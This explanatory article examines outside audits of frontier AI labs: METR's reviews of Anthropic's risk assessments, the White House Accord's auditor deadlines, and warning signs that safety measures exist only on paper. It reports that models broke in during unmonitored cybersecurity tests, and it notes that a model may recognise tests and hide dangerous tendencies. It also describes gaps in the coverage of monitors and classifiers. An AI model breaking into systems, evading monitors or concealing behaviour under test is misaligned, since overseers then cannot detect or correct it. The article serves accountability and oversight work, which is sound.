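METR also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. thezvi had similar doubts without seeing those examples. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably catch a model planning serious harm, but the break-ins in its own cybersecurity tests had gone unnoticed for months. Those tests ran without the usual monitoring, so the missed break-ins are better evidence of gaps in the monitoring's coverage than of poor performance where it is switched on.

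METR had previously accepted a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but other tests and public information persuaded it that the claim was correct.

Anthropic has apparently not published a reply to the October review. One of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, did respond to the November assessment of research speed, from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but the redactions mean the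 public has to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

### The audits promised under the White House Accord

Outside reviews like METR's may soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December the administration met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

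- **By 31 December 2026**, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety. The companies also announce a process for introducing internal controls, partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".
- **By 31 January 2027**, the companies have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance with the Accord.

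The first deadline is only for hiring an auditor. It falls a month before the minimum standards are due, so auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to audit against. There is also no stated minimum for what auditors may see or publish, and no stated penalty for a company that fails.

The rules may become firmer. A government task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report to the president on subjects including standards for advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter also proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Some Democrats in Congress doubt that a task force can substitute for enforceable rules.

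### What an auditor could establish

An auditor with good access could check much of a company's behavior. It could compare the list of places where models run with the list of places monitored. It could measure how long staff took to answer alerts, introduce failures deliberately, and call the on-call staff at 3 a.m. to see whether they can stop a run. It could also compare public claims with private evidence, which is how METR began to doubt Anthropic's monitoring.

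Preparing for an audit can itself uncover problems. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which included the January break-in, in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

Establishing that a model has no dangerous tendencies is much harder. An auditor who finds none faces the same uncertainty as a developer whose tests find none, since the model may have recognised the tests. The finding also goes out of date quickly. METR published its October review 97 days after the date to which Anthropic's assessment applied. If the auditor only checks whether a company meets its own standards, a company with weak standards can pass.

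The answer also depends on who the auditor is. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check on the company. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR employees from auditing Anthropic.

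METR has some financial independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that METR depends on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR has also published findings that embarrassed the companies it studied. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it.

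Anthropic improved the terms in October, a month after Gyges wrote. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

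Six companies looking for auditors by the same date may struggle to find good ones. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation couldn't hire enough researchers even though it had raised the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A large accounting firm could supply more people, but they would need to learn how to investigate an AI model.

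### Signs that a measure exists only on paper

An assessor without METR's access can still learn a lot by asking when each measure was last shown to work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, reports that Anthropic disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company hadn't noticed earlier. If staff had sent a harmless test case every day through each route the classifier was supposed to cover, they would probably have found the gap within a day.

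Another warning sign is that missing data are counted as good news. When METR checked a survey of Anthropic's staff about what the company's models could do, it found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". One answer matters little, but a hospital that made the same mistake with its alerts would record a week with a broken monitor as a week without problems.

A claim of coverage should state the total it is measured against. "We monitor our agents" could mean all of them or only those in one department. thezvi notes that Anthropic's August assessment includes a case where agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and without restrictions. An assessor should ask for a count of every running agent, taken from billing or server records instead of the monitoring team's own list.

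Some oversight powers go unused. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, could have requested an external review of the August assessment but hadn't. There may have been no need, since METR was already reviewing parts of it. But a power probably won't be used in an emergency if nobody can describe what would lead to its use.

A rule is also weak if the people it restrains can change it when it becomes inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls Anthropic's current safety policy a plan and not a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility. A company could keep most of that flexibility and still bind itself by applying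 new rules only to models whose assessment has not yet begun.

Staff are often the first to know that a safety measure exists only on paper. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes Robinson's call to look beyond rules and laws to culture, and adds that determined people can game any rule. An auditor can't measure culture directly, but can ask staff in private who last stopped a launch or a test over a safety concern, and what happened to that person.
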